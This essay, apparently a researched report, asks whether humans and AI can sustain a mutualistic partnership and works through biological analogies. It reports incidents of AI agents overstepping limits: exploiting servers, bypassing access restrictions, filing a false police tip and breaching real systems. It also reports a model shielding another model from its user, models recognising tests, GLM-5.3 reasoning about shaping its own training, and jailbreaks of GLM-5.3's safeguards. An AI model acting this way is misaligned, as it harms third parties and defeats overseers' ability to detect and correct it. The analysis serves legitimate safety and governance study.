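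An AI that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks could keep much less than 46 per cent of its productivity without people, because one failed task can make a whole project fail. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, all of which have to succeed, and nobody corrects any mistakes. If each task succeeds 46 per cent of the time, about one project in 2,400 succeeds. At 79 per cent per task, 9 per cent of projects succeed, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent do. Real agents would do better than this because they can check their work and try again. Even so, AI could go on depending heavily on people through a long period of steady progress, and then lose most of that dependence quickly as the last unreliable steps improve.

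Choosing what to work on may be one of those last steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's capability. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent of it, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

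Anthropic also picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The test shows how fast models are improving, but because it used only bad human choices, it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than people in general.

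Some of the ideas now come from AI as well. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. The Rundown AI reports that one had "no confidence" that the human edge would last. It may be hard to tell when that edge has gone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

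People are harder to replace in the physical world. They manufacture the chips AI runs on, maintain the buildings that house those chips, and operate the grids that power them. Anthropic lists chip production and power grid expansion among the things that could hold AI back even if the models kept improving.

Robots are beginning to take on some physical work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A robot that fails one time in 25 still needs a person nearby, and packing car parts is much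 less demanding than repairing a power station or building a chip factory.

This need gives bargaining power mainly to chip makers, electricity companies, data centre owners and the governments that regulate them. AI researchers have some too, but their employers are paying them to automate their own work. Most other people are easy to replace individually, so they would have bargaining power only if they acted together.

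Humans must also be able to withhold help without losing too much themselves. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. In October its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. The staffing question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the people best placed to refuse to work with AI would already find refusing painful. AI would no longer need human help if it could choose good research problems and robots could build and maintain everything it runs on.

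### Could people switch to a better AI?

Somebody who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another within a minute, far more easily than a cell can replace its mitochondria. Users also have many alternatives. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a Chinese model, describes many companies with models close to the frontier and predicts that the race between them will continue.

Switching can be quick even for heavy users if they have an alternative ready. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where its staff could run the model. In the research OpenAI analysed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2 per cent. Because the other models had been using far more chips, this rise made up for about 85 per cent of the loss.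 Switching would be much harder for a hospital that has built its records and procedures around one model, since it would have to test everything again, or for someone whose AI remembers years of their conversations.

Even a quick switch achieves little if the replacement has the same faults. Suppose each of three AI systems has a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three systems have one is 1 in 8,000. If the three are copies of one model, it is 1 in 20. A thousand copies therefore count as one partner for this purpose, even if they work for different companies. For three models from rival developers, the chance is between these two figures, because developers use similar data and methods.

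Waiting for the next version of a model may not give humans a different partner. OpenAI considers only the next few months when it writes the document that sets out how its models should behave. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that behaviour chosen for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones, because it may carry over by default.

Different models might also side with each other. Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving agents include some in which a model protects another model against the user's instructions. If this were common, customers would face something closer to a cartel than a market.

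Large customers and governments have most of the power to choose, since losing one subscriber hardly affects a company. Competition authorities can help preserve the alternatives. But people have to recognise a better partner before they can choose it, and the experiments on flattery suggest that they often prefer a worse one. Their choice would have little effect if one developer pulled far ahead, or if AI systems and their owners no longer needed customers.

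### Can people catch and correct a misbehaving model?

A fig tree can respond to an uncooperative wasp only through what it does with the fig, whereas a developer can find out why a model misbehaved and retrain, restrict or withdraw it. Developers have accepted some disruption to do so. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after its own agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

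Detection is the weaker half. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its model, Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

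One of these cases took two months to come to light. In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Another failure took even longer to find. During cybersecurity tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of Claude's work and found three such incidents. The search missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records to share with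 METR, so preparing for an outside review improved detection before the reviewers had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. At one minute per record, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million, so Anthropic used Claude for the closer review. This is practical, but it carries the risk Mohseni describes of using AIs to monitor similar AIs. If Claude had a blind spot about some kind of misbehaviour, the Claude doing the review might have it too.

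Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so more tests will not help much if a model can recognise them. OpenAI found that, late in one kind of training, some models wrote such elaborate reasoning about how they were being assessed that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

Outside evaluators provide a partial remedy, but so far they depend on the companies for access. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has announced a pilot with OpenAI that is a step towards placing evaluators inside the company.

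New laws add a duty to report safety incidents. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report within 72 hours or face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

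These laws would have done little about the police tip. A false tip that ends up as spam is probably not a critical safety incident, and a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not make the company look for incidents. The fines are also small. For a developer just above New York's threshold, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If the state caught half of all violations, the expected fine would be at most $500,000, and a company that saved more than that by not reporting would profit unless the damage to its reputation cost it the rest.

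Developers' own safety staff can act first, followed by evaluators, regulators and the courts. All of them would lose much of their power if models learned to recognise tests reliably, or if companies and hospitals came to depend on a model so heavily that nobody could risk switching it off.

### Can people tie an AI's future to human welfare?

A mitochondrion's descendants depend on the reproduction of the cell around it, whereas an AI model's successors depend on revenue, test results and its developer's plans. These are only loosely connected to whether people are better off. Customers will usually leave a product that obviously harms them, but they may keep using one that flatters them.

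People could try to tighten the connection by law. A regulator might allow a company to release a successor only if randomised trials showed that users of the current model were doing better than people without it. Lines of models that harmed their users would then die out, much as a vertically transmitted symbiont dies out with its host. But the trials would need to last months or years, and developers release new models within months. The trials would also miss harm to non-users, and companies would learn to raise whatever was measured, whether or not people were better off.

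Such a rule would work partly by selection, so it would not require the models to care about having successors. It would give a model that did care a reason to help people, but also a reason to fake the results.

Humans could instead train the AI itself to care about people. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

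A trained concern for people has a serious weakness as a substitute for a shared fate, because it ties an AI to people only in the situations the training reached, whereas a mitochondrion is tied to its cell in every environment. The situation that matters most, in which an AI could do without people and knows it, has never occurred, and developers can only imitate it in tests that the AI may recognise. If Forethought is right that behaviour carries over from one model to the next, a concern that is too narrow could also persist for generations.

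A small number of employees at each AI company have the most influence over this condition, because they decide how a model should behave and train it to do so. Their work could fail without anyone noticing if a model learned to act as though it cared about people when someone was likely to check, but not otherwise. A tie based on money would also break if AI systems owned enough resources to pay for their own successors.

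### Who decides which models get copied?

People firmly control the reproduction of the strongest models, because the companies that own them keep the weights (the models' parameters) on their own computers.

A company gives up this control when it publishes the weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone can now download the model from its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, and run it on suitable machines. Z.ai cannot recall or retrain those copies, or find out what people do with them.

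Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse. In simulated attacks, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team published its findings through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately also rated GLM-5.3's hacking abilities highly.

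Downloadable models do strengthen another safeguard, because they give people more choice. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer raises the price, changes the model or goes out of business. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their systems too. But there is a trade-off between a wide choice of models and firm control over copying.

GLM-5.3 raises a different problem for the people who train it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training. In some cases it considered that a bad action, if rewarded, might make similar actions more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this reasoning while reading records of routine tests at Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted the model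 to think about this, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason in the same way, behaving well during training so that its developers would leave its goals alone, then pursuing them after release. They suspect that this habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out what its training would reward. The examples show that a model can think about how its behaviour affects its own selection, which dairy cows don't do, but they don't show that it can control that selection.

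Højmark and Newman recommend that evaluators look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. Developers might use it to learn why deception is spreading while they can still change the training.

Senior managers at a few companies control the copying of the most capable models, and governments can constrain those companies through rules on chips and training. Control over a model ends if someone publishes or steals its weights. People could lose control more generally if AI took over designing its successors and humans merely approved plans they could no longer understand.

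### Three plans for a stable partnership

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* combines several of these conditions in a mathematical model of "conditional mutualism". In the model, people and AI provide each other with physical, psychological and social benefits. Conflict reduces these benefits, and governance stabilises the relationship. In simulations, well-governed partnerships scored highly for coexistence, with little domination by either side. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, keep benefits low, or leave AI too little freedom to develop.

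The proposal's most useful principle is reversibility, the idea that people should be able to undo an arrangement that turns out badly. However, governance in this model is a term in an equation that a modeller can increase at will. A real government may not be able to strengthen its governance of AI once AI is more capable than the people trying to govern it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes more concrete proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the plan's five principles one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under the plan, developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators nearly as much access as an employee has. The plan would also limit how fast AI could be used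 to build better AI and provide a way to slow the most advanced development as a whole. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Most of the plan strengthens detection and the control of reproduction. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most about four to six such generations a year, but would not limit how large a step each one could take. Anthropic's recent record suggests the wait may be too short. It would have been about long enough to discover the false police tip, but would have ended months before anyone found the January incident.

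A speed limit would also have to cover more than one model at a time. When OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the chips went to other models. The company concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should include what happens to computing power freed by new restrictions.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Amodei compares outside monitoring by METR to the oversight of banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without penalties, better monitoring would not deter anyone.

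Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary monitoring. In the November plan, however, Amodei asks for legislation, and the power to block a training run would allow a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for mandatory safety rules, along with a voluntary slowdown. A company that wants to be regulated may still want rules that suit it, so the details of the rules matter more than industry leaders' endorsements.

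In *Can Evolution Teach AI?*, Eagleman (2026) talks to the evolutionary biologist Athena Aktipis about how trillions of cells act as one body, and what models of cooperation might mean for living with AI. Aktipis treats cancer as a form of cheating, in which some cells multiply and take resources at the expense of the rest. Almost all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and die if the body dies, so they share a fate more closely than people and AI are ever likely to. Yet cancer still occurs, and large animals could not live long without ways to suppress it.

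The body guards against cancer in layers. Inside each cell, genes such as *TP53* can stop the cell from dividing if its DNA is damaged, or make it destroy itself. Neighbouring cells restrict its growth, and the immune system kills many of the abnormal cells that remain. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, whereas people have one, which may help explain why elephants get relatively little cancer despite their size.

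A similar system for AI would limit copying by default, not only after a model does harm. It would include shutdown mechanisms within each model, limits on its computing power, and outside monitors different enough from the model that the same flaw would be unlikely to disable them all. These controls could also go too far, just as the immune system sometimes attacks healthy tissue.

The comparison has an important limit, because an AI could study the defences against it before acting and might be able to survive without its host. A tumour evolves ways around the body's defences by trial and error, and nearly always dies with its host.

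### Which conditions would last longest?

As AI becomes more capable, some of these conditions will probably weaken much sooner than others. The following order runs from the most to the least durable:

1. **Shared fate**, provided that it takes the form of an AI that values human welfare. Nothing else on the list would still protect people if AI no longer needed them and could evade their monitors. If Mohseni is right about insatiable goals, however, a more capable AI would also have to be more closely aligned.
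2. **Control of reproduction.** People can use this before a dangerous model exists, and large data centres are hard to hide. It weakens as AI does more of the research, and a single leak can end it for a particular model.
3. **Detection and sanctions.** People can retrain or withdraw a model for as long as they control the computers it runs on. But they have to know that something is wrong, and a more capable model is likely to be better at hiding it.
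4. **Continued need.** This shrinks as AI becomes more independent, and companies are working to make that happen. Physical work may keep people necessary for some time after AI can do the research.
5. **Partner choice.** This depends on other conditions on the list. A threat to leave matters only while the other side needs the customer, and a choice between models helps only if people can tell which one is better.

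People today can choose among many AI companies and still do a great deal that AI cannot, but nobody knows how to make an AI care about people reliably in situations it has not encountered. Control over AI reproduction is the most valuable condition in the near term because people already have most of it and can use it to gain time to work on alignment.
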